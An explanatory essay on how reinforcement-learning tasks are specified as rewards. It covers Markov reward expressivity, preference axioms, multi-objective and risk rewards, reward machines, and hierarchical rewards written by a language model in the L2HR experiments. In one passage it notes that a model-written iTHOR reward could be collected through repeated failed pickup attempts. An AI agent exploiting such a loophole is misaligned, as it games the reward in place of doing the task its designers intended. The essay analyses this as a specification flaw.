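The fixed order is good enough if the customer doesn't care which item comes first, training is reliable, and nobody else touches the sink. The robot may take a few extra steps when an egg is nearer. In a kitchen shared with people, the robot will eventually face a situation that the fixed order scores wrongly.

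### Three meanings of "task"

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the question for small, fully known environments. They considered three things that a designer might mean by a task:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Every policy in the set should have the highest possible expected return, and every other policy should have less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in return as long as all of them beat all the others.
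- *An ordering of policies.* The designer might call some policies excellent, some adequate and some bad, and have no view on the rest.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* The designer ranks particular runs of a fixed length. This allows requirements such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a halfway point within 20.

They proved that, for each of these meanings, some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example that covers all three has two states and two actions, and the agent should use a different action in each state.

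A cleaning robot could face the same problem with two rooms and two cloths, one red and one blue. It may use either cloth in the kitchen but must use the other in the bathroom. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then either cloth is an optimal choice in each room, so using the red cloth in both rooms is also optimal. Abel and colleagues showed that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not solve the problem in this example.

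The looser version of the first meaning helps in some cases. If every policy is acceptable except using the red cloth in both rooms, the designer can give a lower reward for using the red cloth. The three acceptable policies then receive different total rewards, but each receives more than the forbidden one.

Some of the impossible tasks are less interesting, such as requiring a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward function can enforce this, because policies that differ only in that state always earn the same reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* excludes such cases on the grounds that the policies lead to identical experience, so there is no reason to prefer one over another.

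To test how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward function, Abel and colleagues generated 200 random sets for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets are a poor guide to what people ask for, so designers cannot use these results to estimate how often a real requirement cannot be expressed as a reward.

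There is also good news for designers. If $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$, its expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

A policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so "policy 1 beats policy 2" is a linear inequality in the unknown numbers $R(s,a)$. Linear programming can either find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. For a set of acceptable policies, the only comparisons needed are with policies that differ from one of them in a single action. The running time is polynomial in the size of the designer's description of the problem.

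This method requires the designer to know the transition probabilities and list the acceptable policies or rankings, which is realistic only for small problems. A reward found for one environment also may not work in another. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits them all.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

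*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses five conditions to determine which of a person's preferences a Markov reward can represent. The preferences are between *prospects*, which are probability distributions over histories of what the agent observes and does. Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | In plain words | A requirement that breaks it |
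|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | "I cannot weigh patients' privacy against their comfort" |
| Transitivity | Preferences never go round in a circle | "Settle every comparison by a majority vote of the three managers" |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, never reverses the preference | "Block the corridor on at most 10% of trips" |
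| Continuity | Some gamble between a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a middling one | "Accept no extra risk of injury to save time" |
| Temporal γ-indifference | An earlier event can change how much later outcomes matter, but not which of them is better | "Alternate apples and eggs" |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three managers rank three plans from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

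The corridor rule breaks independence in a less obvious way. Suppose a fast route blocks the corridor on 20% of trips and a slow route never does. Under the 10% limit, the manager has to choose the slow route. Now suppose a porter makes half the deliveries and never blocks the corridor. The fast route would block it on only 10% of all trips, so the manager prefers the fast route. The porter's half is the same whichever route the robot takes, but adding it reverses the manager's choice. Constrained training, which sets limits of this kind, therefore covers requirements that no single reward can express.

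The fifth axiom rules out the alternating robot. If a person's preferences satisfy all five, there is a utility function $u$ over histories such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t$ is one step, $h$ is what follows it, $r$ is a Markov reward and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. For two possible continuations $h_1$ and $h_2$, this gives

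$$u(t \cdot h_1) - u(t \cdot h_2) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(h_1) - u(h_2)\big).$$

Because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, no earlier step can reverse the ranking of two continuations. Alternation requires such a reversal, since an egg is the better next delivery after an apple but the worse one after an egg.

Conversely, if a Markov reward of this form represents the preferences, they satisfy all five axioms. If the preferences satisfy only the first four, a reward can still represent them. The designer can set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward may depend on the entire history. Sutton's hypothesis does not mention the Markov property, so a defender can accept the alternation example and keep the hypothesis.

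Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a closely related axiom, *memorylessness*, under which a person comparing possible futures can ignore the past. They find it reasonable where the present state contains everything relevant to predicting what happens next. The axiom can fail even then. In the kitchen, the counts in the sink and the robot's position and load are enough to predict the effect of every action, but not to judge whether the robot has followed its instructions.

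### Several objectives at once

Skalse and Abate studied three common classes of requirement. The first is tasks with several reward functions, such as one for speed and one for quiet. They proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies correctly for such a task, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards also does. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express any way of combining objectives that is not equivalent to a weighted sum. The result resembles economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining several people's utilities into one.

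Suppose a hospital scores three ways of running its robot, out of 10:

| Setting | Speed | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Silent | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on quiet, the fast setting scores $10w$ and the silent one $10(1-w)$. The larger of these is always at least 5, while the balanced setting always scores 4, so no weights select it. A manager who judges each setting by its lower score would prefer the balanced one. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between fast and silent would average 5 on both speed and quiet, but the patients' ward would be noisy about half the days.

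Skalse and Abate show that, apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward cannot express a strict ranking of objectives, a count of how many targets the agent meets, or an instruction to maximise one objective once another reaches a threshold.

On the three maps, a large enough hazard penalty made the rescue robot rank deliveries, hazards and steps correctly because its moves had certain outcomes. This is consistent with the result on strict rankings. Suppose instead that walking past a hazard carries a 1% chance of slipping into it, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step and 3.5 for entering a hazard cell. The expected hazard penalty is 0.035, which is less than the penalty for one step, so the robot will not take even one extra step to avoid the risk. A hazard penalty above 10 would fix this case, but a 0.1% chance would need a penalty above 100, and no finite penalty works for every probability.

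Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) analyse this kind of priority in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Under their "Safety First" axiom, any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. This violates continuity. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have a utility, but that it may be a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. With a single kind of unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe, then maximises the ordinary reward among policies that tie on safety.

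Agents with ranked rewards can follow simpler policies than agents under constraints sometimes need. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of states and actions and suitable discounting, an agent with ranked rewards always has a best policy that doesn't randomise and is best from every starting state. Under constraints, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on the starting state.

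However, a strict ranking is a drastic requirement. A real robot is never perfectly safe, and two policies rarely have exactly the same risk, so Safety First, taken literally, would make the robot walk any distance to reduce the chance of an accident by one in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. They add that a simpler scalar reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

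### Risk and possibility

A cautious customer might prefer a robot that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second robot averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The first robot then scores 2.24, and the second averages 1.66.

Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward cannot express this flattening. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, including those the environment makes impossible, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no new reward can have a return equal to the square root of the old return. A particular environment may allow more freedom. For example, if each state can be reached in only one way, the whole history can be read from the state and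 any transformation is possible.

Skalse and Abate call their last class *modal* tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. One example is "Always be able to get back to the charging station." A robot can obey this rule without ever going back, and it can break it by entering a room whose door locks behind it, even if it had no plans to leave.

For any one building, the designer can write an ordinary reward that penalises every state with no way back, but the list of those states depends on the building. Skalse and Abate proved that no ordinary reward expresses a modal task in all environments, unless the modal part makes no real difference. They consider it unsatisfactory to write a separate reward for each building, because the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that the designer does not fully know. This objection is weaker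 where the designer has a reliable map, as for the rescue robot, because a program can then compute the list.

Requirements like this can make an agent more robust. A robot trained in simulation to avoid states *near* danger has some margin of safety if the simulator underestimates the danger.

### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to the alternation example is to add the missing information to the state. One bit that records whether the last delivery was an apple or an egg is enough. The bit has no meaning before the first delivery, but the state already distinguishes that case because the sink is empty. The robot then loses a point each time it delivers an item of the same type as the one before. AEAE and EAEA both score 0, AEEA and EAAE lose one point, and AAEE and EEAA lose two. This expresses the whole specification, and it still works if someone else makes the first delivery,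 as long as the bit is updated.

The bit has to be an input to the policy as well as to the reward function. Otherwise the robot would get different rewards in situations it cannot tell apart.

Memory can also handle some attitudes to risk. Suppose the state includes the total reward so far, $G$, and the designer wants the robot to maximise the expected value of $f(\text{total})$ for some flattening function $f$. Without discounting, the designer can replace each reward $r$ with

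$$f(G + r) - f(G).$$

These rewards add up to $f(\text{total}) - f(0)$, so maximising them produces the cautious behaviour. However, the agent has to learn what to do at every possible running total. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), an overview of ways to represent goals, cites recent work that uses a similar record to keep a total within a chosen range.

### Reward machines and temporal logic

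For more complicated rules, designers can use a *reward machine*. This is a small diagram of memory states, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next machine state after each step in the environment, and a rule that gives the reward function for each such change. The machine for apples and eggs has three states:

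| Memory | Robot delivers an apple | Robot delivers an egg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0, move to "apple last" | 0, move to "egg last" |
| Apple last | −1, stay | 0, move to "egg last" |
| Egg last | 0, move to "apple last" | −1, stay |

The agent trains on pairs $(s, u)$, where $s$ is the state of the kitchen and $u$ is the state of the machine. The reward is Markov again on these pairs, so ordinary algorithms apply.

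The number of pairs can grow quickly. A machine with three states can triple the size of the problem, and ten independent rules, each with its own three-state machine, can multiply it by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. Many combinations may never occur, and a neural network can share what it learns between similar ones, but the agent still has more to learn.

*Temporal logic* lets the designer write the rule as a formula instead of a diagram. Linear temporal logic adds four operators to ordinary logic: next ($\bigcirc$), always ($\square$), eventually ($\diamondsuit$) and until ($\mathcal{U}$). If $a$ means "the robot delivers an apple" and $e$ means "the robot delivers an egg", then half of the alternation rule is

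$$\square\big(a \rightarrow \bigcirc\,((\neg a\ \mathcal{U}\ e) \lor \square \neg a)\big).$$

In words, after every apple there is no further apple until an egg has arrived, or there are no more apples at all. The other half of the formula swaps $a$ and $e$. The agent maximises the probability that its whole run satisfies the formula. Software can translate such a formula into an automaton, which supplies the memory but can be much larger than the formula.

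Sources disagree about whether linear temporal logic is more expressive than reward machines. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks reward machines lower because they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot specify what happens over an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues proved that each can express a task that the other cannot. The disagreement probably arises because the 2026 paper compares which sequences of events a designer can describe, whereas Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of policies. A linear temporal logic formula is either true or false of a run, so it cannot give partial credit, while a reward machine can deduct one point for each repeated delivery.

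Linear temporal logic cannot express "always be able to get back", because it describes only what happens, not what could happen. Skalse and Abate note that computation tree logic, which covers branching possibilities, can express many such statements.

With either method, someone still has to write the rule down precisely. "Alternate" doesn't specify whether a dropped egg counts if the robot fetches another, whether the rule restarts each morning, or what should happen when there are three apples but only one egg. The robot also needs a reliable way to detect each event, because a missed delivery puts the memory in the wrong state and makes every later reward wrong. For apples and eggs, the memory changes only when a delivery ends, so the designer could use it just for choosing the next subtask and leave it out of the robot's moment-to-moment control.

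### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accepted much of this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), but objected to the assumption that reward is a single number.

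Silver and his co-authors, as quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, argue that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They regard maximising a single reward as the general problem, and methods for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases of it.

Vamplew and colleagues reverse this argument. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so the list is more general. Weighted sums miss some good compromises, like the hospital's balanced setting, and cannot represent strict priorities. An agent that receives separate rewards for speed and quiet can also learn policies for several trade-offs at once and switch between them when the night shift begins. If it had received only their sum, it would have to retrain. They add that animals have separate drives to eat, drink and avoid pain, and that maximising a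 single number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

The theorems partly support both sides. Silver and his co-authors are right about risk if the reward may depend on the agent's history, but Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward on the original state is not enough. Vamplew and colleagues are right that lists of rewards are more general than a single reward, but an agent cannot act on a list until someone supplies a rule for combining its entries. If the resulting preferences satisfy the five axioms, a single Markov reward can represent them.

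The evidence from biology is weaker because it shows how animals are built, which doesn't prove that a single reward could never be enough. Singh and colleagues' simulated agents managed hunger and thirst with a single reward, because their state recorded both. Vamplew and colleagues themselves describe evolution as a process with a single objective that produced animals with many objectives.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Singh and Precup co-wrote both *Reward is Enough* and the 2021 proof that Markov rewards cannot express every task. The two papers are consistent because a single reward might be enough for intelligence to develop and still be unable to express a particular hospital's rules for its robot.

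Adding memory narrows the disagreement to preferences that break one of the first four axioms, such as limits on averages and absolute priorities. A designer has to implement the rule that the hospital has adopted, whether or not it satisfies the axioms, even if a defender of single rewards can call the preference behind it confused. The defender might point out that someone who claims to accept no risk for any saving of time still sends the robot out each morning.

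*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the reward function should be eliminated because maximising reward destroys interpretability and restricts the range of possible solutions. It proposes planning instead with predictions of whether each subtask will meet its goal and respect its constraints.

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. The most expressive ones, such as assigning an arbitrary score to every possible trajectory, are probably too hard to optimise in general. The researchers advise practitioners to learn several and choose among them according to the task.

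## Separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out

The household robot's two requirements apply at different times. The rule about alternating between apples and eggs applies only when the robot chooses what to fetch next, but it must keep 1.5 metres from the stool at every step of a trip for an egg. A designer can write one reward for choosing subtasks and another for carrying them out, instead of a single function $R(s,a)$ that covers both, and train a policy on each reward.

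This is a form of *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a long task as a series of shorter ones. The hierarchy here consists of subtasks, whereas the hierarchy Bukharin and colleagues used in HERON is a ranking of signals by importance.

### Options and two-level policies

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proposed treating a subtask as an extended kind of action, which they called an *option*. An option has three parts:

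- The initiation set contains the states in which the agent may start the option.
- The option's policy chooses actions while the option is running.
- The termination condition $\beta(s)$ gives the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

An option to open a door, for example, is available only where there is a door. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so an agent can choose among single actions and longer options in the same way.

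An agent with options makes decisions at two levels. A high-level policy chooses an option, and the option's low-level policy chooses actions until the option stops and the high-level policy chooses again. The rescue robot has four options, each lasting up to about ten steps: go to a food parcel and pick it up, deliver food, and the same two for medical supplies. Each item needs one pickup and one delivery, so to deliver four items the high-level policy makes eight decisions in an episode of roughly forty steps.

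Options last for different lengths of time, so the high-level problem is a *semi-Markov decision process*, a Markov decision process in which each choice also has a duration. If an option takes ten steps, the reward for the next one is discounted by $\gamma^{10}$.

Unlike an agent with a single Markov policy, a two-level agent remembers which option it is running. Suppose the household robot stands empty-handed in the middle of the kitchen. It moves towards the eggs if it is running "pick up an egg" and towards the apples if it is running "pick up an apple", although the state is the same. Sutton and colleagues point out that the agent's choice of single actions is therefore usually not Markov, even if the high-level policy and every option are.

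### Earlier two-level methods

Researchers trained two-level agents with separate rewards long before anyone used such rewards for behaviour specifications. In 1992, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described a chain of learning programs called managers and sub-managers. Each manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it and rewards it for completing that task. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

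Under the principle of *reward hiding*, a sub-manager is rewarded for doing what its manager ordered, even if the order was a mistake, and gets no reward for helping the manager in some other way. The lower levels can therefore learn useful skills before the agent has reached the overall goal. Under *information hiding*, each manager sees the situation only at the level of detail of its own orders.

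Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter again, down to single squares, and gave each region a manager. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. At first the feudal agent took longer to reach the goal than an ordinary Q-learner, because many of its moves did not carry out the managers' orders. Later it overtook the Q-learner. The pattern was similar after they moved the goal, since the agent already knew how to get around. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

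The division into regions also had drawbacks. At one square, the trained agent went north although south was better. A manager that sees only which quarter the agent is in may lack information it needs, such as which side of a wall the agent is on. Dayan and Hinton warn that this can make a problem impossible to solve.

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jiang, Gu and colleagues trained a simulated agent to push coloured objects around a surface. Its high-level policy issues instructions, as sentences, about how the objects should be arranged, and its low-level policy tries to carry them out. The low level earns 1 when its action satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise. This reward is rare early in training, so Jiang and colleagues also relabel failed attempts. If the agent was told to put one ball beside another and instead put it behind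 a cube, they train on the attempt as though it had been told to put the ball behind the cube.

The two levels train separately, so one low-level policy can serve many high-level tasks. A person can also read the language instructions that pass between the two policies as the agent works and find out where a plan went wrong. But the low-level reward depends only on how the objects end up, so the agent earns the same reward however roughly it pushes them. The instructions also don't include the designer's requirements for how the task is done.

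Some methods train both levels together. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), for example, learns options at the same time as the policy that combines them. This can be unstable because the low-level policy keeps changing during training, so the results of a given high-level choice keep changing too (Singh, Bhattacharyya and Namboodiri, *LGR2*, 2024).

### Hierarchical Reward Design from Language

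In these methods, the extra low-level reward helps the agent complete its subtasks. Qian and colleagues treated the choice of both rewards as a design problem and included behaviour specifications in the goal. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (HRDL), the designer starts with a task reward, a reward for completing subtasks, and a written description of the required behaviour, then looks for the two specification rewards that lead to the policy with the highest fitness.

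The high-level specification reward is $\tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$, where $o^-$ is the option that has just ended, $s$ is the current state, and $o$ is the option that the agent chooses next. The low-level one is $\tilde r_L(s, o, a)$, where $o$ is the option under way and $a$ is a single action. The agent trains on the sums

$$r_H = r_{\text{opt}} + \tilde r_H \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_L = r_p + \tilde r_L.$$

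Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the task reward that the agent expects to collect while the option runs. With no discounting, it is $30 - 9 = 21$ points for a food delivery that takes the rescue robot nine steps, and $-5$ for a five-step walk to a parcel. $r_p$ is a *pseudo-reward* for progress on the current subtask. The low level earns it whether or not the subtask was a good choice, as in the feudal maze.

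The alternation rule goes into $\tilde r_H$. The robot earns points for choosing "pick up an egg" if the previous option was "place an apple", and for choosing "pick up an apple" if it was "place an egg". The stool rule goes into $\tilde r_L$, which subtracts points when the robot is near the stool, but only during the two options that involve an egg.

With separate rewards, the high-level policy can also choose a subtask without accounting for the penalties incurred in carrying it out. The hazard penalty in $\tilde r_L$ trains the rescue robot's movements but is not part of $r_H$. Suppose the robot had to deliver either a food parcel or a medical kit, and the only way home from the food passed through hazards. If the food were slightly nearer, the high-level policy would choose it, because its reward would not include the penalty. A designer could correct this by adding the expected penalty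 to $\tilde r_H$. The problem does not arise in Rescue World, where the robot has to deliver everything.

### From written requirements to trained policies

Qian and colleagues' algorithm for HRDL, called *L2HR* (Language to Hierarchical Rewards), uses a language model to write both specification rewards as computer programs. It works as follows:

1. The designer writes a prompt for the low level. It describes the task and the approximate size of the task reward, and includes parts of the environment's code, a list of options and actions, the requirement in plain English, and some coding rules. It leaves out the task reward's code.
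2. The language model writes eight candidate functions independently.
3. A program discards candidates that do not compile or that use variables outside the permitted list.
4. L2HR trains a low-level policy on each remaining candidate plus the pseudo-reward. It keeps the policies that complete enough subtasks.
5. The language model writes eight candidates for the high level from a second prompt, and the program checks them in the same way.
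6. L2HR pairs each valid high-level candidate with one of the low-level policies it kept, and trains a high-level policy on the candidate plus the task reward.
7. It returns every pair that earns enough task reward.

Low-level training finishes before high-level training begins, so the high-level policy does not have to adjust to a changing low-level policy. In L2HR, no person or program scores how well a policy follows the requirement. A pair can pass every check and still violate the requirement, so someone has to watch the agents that pass and choose one.

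One high-level function for the household robot gives 8 points when the robot picks up a different type of object from the one it last placed, and subtracts 2 when it repeats a type unnecessarily. A delivery earns 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1, so a subtask of 30 steps loses up to 3. Qian and colleagues had found that alternation was very sensitive to the size of the reward, and in the prompt they told the model to choose a bonus well above the total step penalty but below the reward for a delivery. The designer still had to think about weights, as with any other penalty or bonus.

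### The three environments

Qian and colleagues tested L2HR in Rescue World, in iTHOR (the simulated home with the apples and eggs), and in Kitchen, where the agent chops vegetables for a salad. Rescue World and iTHOR each have eight subtasks, and Kitchen has five in a strict sequence. In Kitchen, ready-made controllers carry out the subtasks, so only the high level needs a specification reward.

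The experiment compared three kinds of training. The first used only the task reward and the pseudo-reward, the second added a flat specification reward, $\tilde r_{\text{flat}}(s,a)$, and the third added hierarchical specification rewards. All the agents had two levels. In the flat version, the low level received $\tilde r_{\text{flat}}$ at each step, and the high level received the expected total of $\tilde r_{\text{flat}}$ over each option.

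In a preliminary test, the experimenters wrote the rewards by hand. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote 24 candidate rewards for each method in each environment, eight in each of three rounds. The table gives the percentage of policies that earned the highest possible score for following the requirements. For model-written rewards, it counts only policies that also completed the task.

| Requirement | Hand-written flat | Hand-written hierarchical | Model-written flat | Model-written hierarchical |
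|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 77 |
| Rescue World: avoid hazards when loaded | 80 | 80 | 62.5 | 77 |
| Rescue World: both | 0 | 80 | 12.5 | 69 |
| iTHOR: alternate apples and eggs | 0 | 100 | 0 | 87.5 |
| iTHOR: avoid the stool for eggs | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| iTHOR: both | 0 | 100 | 0 | 62.5 |
| Kitchen: chop in the given order | 100 | 100 | 10 | 93 |

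The hand-written hierarchical rewards show that ordinary learning algorithms can train a good agent from two rewards. The language model's rewards did almost as well as the hand-written ones in Rescue World and Kitchen, but considerably worse in iTHOR.

Its flat rewards were much worse. They also had more coding errors than its hierarchical rewards in every environment, and agents trained on them completed the task less often. In Rescue World and iTHOR, the model often used a variable for the type of the last delivery, although the state contained no such variable. One Rescue World function sets this variable to −1, with a comment that the value should come from context. No object on the map has the code −1, so the function never gives its bonus for picking up the same type again.

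A flat reward function for iTHOR treats the last item delivered as an apple if any apple is in the sink. It also gives 5 points when the robot attempts to pick up or put down an object, as long as an item of the supposedly correct type remains on the table. The function does not check what the robot picks up or whether the attempt succeeds, so a robot could earn the bonus by repeating failed attempts. In iTHOR, agents trained on flat rewards averaged −35.2 for avoiding the stool, lower than the −23.4 for agents trained without any specification reward.

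### How many candidates worked

The table's success rates for model-written rewards count only candidates that completed the task, and would be lower if they counted every candidate. With only 24 candidates, the hierarchical method's 69.23% in Rescue World can only mean 9 out of 13, so 13 candidates completed the task and 9 of those fully met both requirements. Out of all 24, that is 37.5%. In Kitchen, the method's rate falls from 93% to 13 out of 24, or 54%. The figures for flat rewards are at most 3 out of 24 in Rescue World and 1 out of 24 in Kitchen. The hierarchical method still leads when every candidate is counted, so the exclusion of failed candidates does not explain its lead.

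The 69% is still the more useful figure for someone who runs L2HR, because the algorithm removes the failures. But 4 of the 13 surviving pairs in Rescue World did not fully follow both rules, and the algorithm does not identify them.

### Ratings by people

Qian and colleagues asked people to rate videos of agents in either Rescue World or Kitchen. Of the 40 participants, 30 passed attention checks, 15 for each environment. Each person watched agents trained with both methods, without knowing which was which. The videos showed only agents that had completed the task.

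| Requirement | Flat, average rating out of 5 | Hierarchical, average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: finish one type first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chop in the given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Both methods received similar ratings for avoiding the hazards. In Rescue World, 54% of the hierarchical policies received a perfect overall score from every participant who rated them, compared with 12.5% of the flat ones. In Kitchen, the figures were 71% and 10%.

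The ratings suggest that the experimenters' scores measured something other people could also see. However, participants had the requirements in front of them, so they judged whether an agent had followed the rules, not whether a rescue service or a household would want those rules.

### The proof that hierarchical rewards are more expressive

Qian and colleagues claim that hierarchical rewards are strictly more expressive than flat ones. To prove this, they must show that hierarchical rewards can express everything that flat rewards can, and at least one thing more.

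A designer can write any flat reward as a hierarchical one by using the same low-level reward for every option, $\tilde r_L(s,o,a) = \tilde r_{\text{flat}}(s,a)$, and setting the high-level reward to the expected total of $\tilde r_{\text{flat}}$ over the option.

For the choice of subtasks, suppose that options $o_1$ and $o_1'$ both end in the same state $s^*$. The designer wants $o_2$ to follow $o_1$, and $o_2'$ to follow $o_1'$. A flat reward has the same values in $s^*$ however the agent got there. A high-level reward can satisfy

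$$\tilde r_H(o_1, s^*, o_2) > \tilde r_H(o_1, s^*, o) \quad \text{for every } o \neq o_2,$$

with a matching inequality for $o_1'$ and $o_2'$.

How an agent should carry out a subtask can depend on the current option. For example, an empty-handed robot beside the stool should lose points if it is going for an egg but not if it is going for an apple. The state and action may be the same in both cases, and a flat reward would then be the same too.

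The proof is correct for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. But the argument about subtasks holds only if two histories end in the same state, which depends on the environment.

### What a flat reward could do in these environments

In Rescue World, the state already contains most of the information needed to apply the order rule. It includes a map of undelivered supplies, as Qian and colleagues' appendix shows. One of the model-written high-level functions counts the food and medicine on this map, and the flat functions had access to the same map. A designer could use it to write a flat reward that produces the required order, though Qian and colleagues do not discuss this option.

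The simplest version subtracts points when the robot picks up medicine while any food remains on the map. A robot trained well on this reward delivers all the food and then all the medicine, as required, however many parcels there are. Following this order adds little travel, because every delivery ends at the same place. After the first trip, each remaining parcel needs one journey out and one back, whatever the order.

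This reward also penalises a robot that delivers all the medicine first, although the rule allows that. On the sample map, with two parcels of each type, a flat reward can avoid this too. After one delivery, the map shows one parcel of the type that the robot has started and two of the other. The reward subtracts points for picking up the type with two parcels left when there is only one of the other. With F for food and M for medicine, the six possible orders then score as follows:

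| Order | Follows the rule? | Penalties from the flat reward | Breaches of the rule as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFMM | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| MMFF | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| FMMF | No | 1 | 1 |
| MFFM | No | 1 | 1 |
| FMFM | No | 1 | 2 |
| MFMF | No | 1 | 2 |

The flat reward distinguishes every run that follows the rule from every run that breaks it, but it cannot be used to count the breaches. This is because, once one parcel of each type is left, the robot should continue with the type it delivered last, and the map does not show which type that was. The missing information matters for a robot that has already made a mistake or shares the site with another robot, but not for one that follows the rule from the start.

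Flat rewards can therefore do better than the 0% that hand-written ones scored in Rescue World. Agents trained on the hand-written reward averaged 6.8 points for order, no better than the 11.2 of agents trained without any specification reward, which suggests that the hand-written reward did not help with order.

In iTHOR, the histories do end in the same state, because the state does not record the order of deliveries. As in the earlier alternation example, a flat reward can train the robot to deliver apple, egg, apple, egg, but it cannot express the whole rule. The experiment scored what the trained robot did, so delivering in that fixed order would have earned full marks. The fixed order would also determine which item an empty-handed robot was fetching, so a flat reward could penalise being near the stool only on trips for eggs.

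The hand-written flat reward for the stool kept the robot away from it for apples as well as eggs, whereas the hierarchical reward did so only for eggs. The percentages do not show this advantage, because the score did not penalise unnecessary detours and the flat reward still earned 100%.

### The part played by memory

In the proof about subtasks, the high-level reward takes the previous option as an input, which the flat reward does not. The usual fix for the alternation example is to add the last delivery to the state, which removes this difference without separate levels. Qian and colleagues do much the same in their formal model, where the high-level state is the pair $(o^-, s)$. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) cites a related proof that the usual semi-Markov treatment of options is equivalent to a model in which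 each option depends on the state and the previous option.

A flat reward could also specify manner, distinguishing trips for eggs from trips for apples, if the state included the current option. But an agent without options has no such label to add to the state, so this part of the advantage depends more closely on having two levels.

The previous option also gives $\tilde r_H$ only a short memory. Suppose a kitchen robot must wash its gripper after touching raw egg and before touching lettuce, and the state does not record whether the gripper is clean. If the robot cracks an egg and goes straight to the lettuce, $\tilde r_H$ can penalise that choice. If it wipes the table in between, the previous option is "wipe the table", and the reward is the same as if it had never touched the egg. A reward machine with one extra memory state would handle this rule. Qian and colleagues regard reward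 machines as complementary, and note that researchers have yet to study how easily people can specify them.

### Why the hierarchical rewards did better

Kitchen provides the clearest evidence that flat rewards were much harder for the language model to write, even when they could express the specification. Flat rewards can express the chopping order there because the state shows which vegetables the agent has already chopped, and the hand-written flat reward scored 100%. Yet only one flat reward written by the language model succeeded. To recognise chopping from a single movement, a flat function has to use coordinates to determine which counter the agent is facing and what lies on it, whereas a high-level function can check whether the next option is "Chop Onion".

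In Rescue World and iTHOR, the missing memory and the difficulty of the code both put flat rewards at a disadvantage. The prompts also differed. For hierarchical rewards, the model received the order rule and the manner rule in separate prompts and wrote a function for each. For flat rewards, it received both rules in one prompt, without the description of the options, and had to write one function for both. Splitting the flat request in two would have been a fairer comparison. In Kitchen, each prompt contained only one rule, so the combined request cannot explain the gap there.

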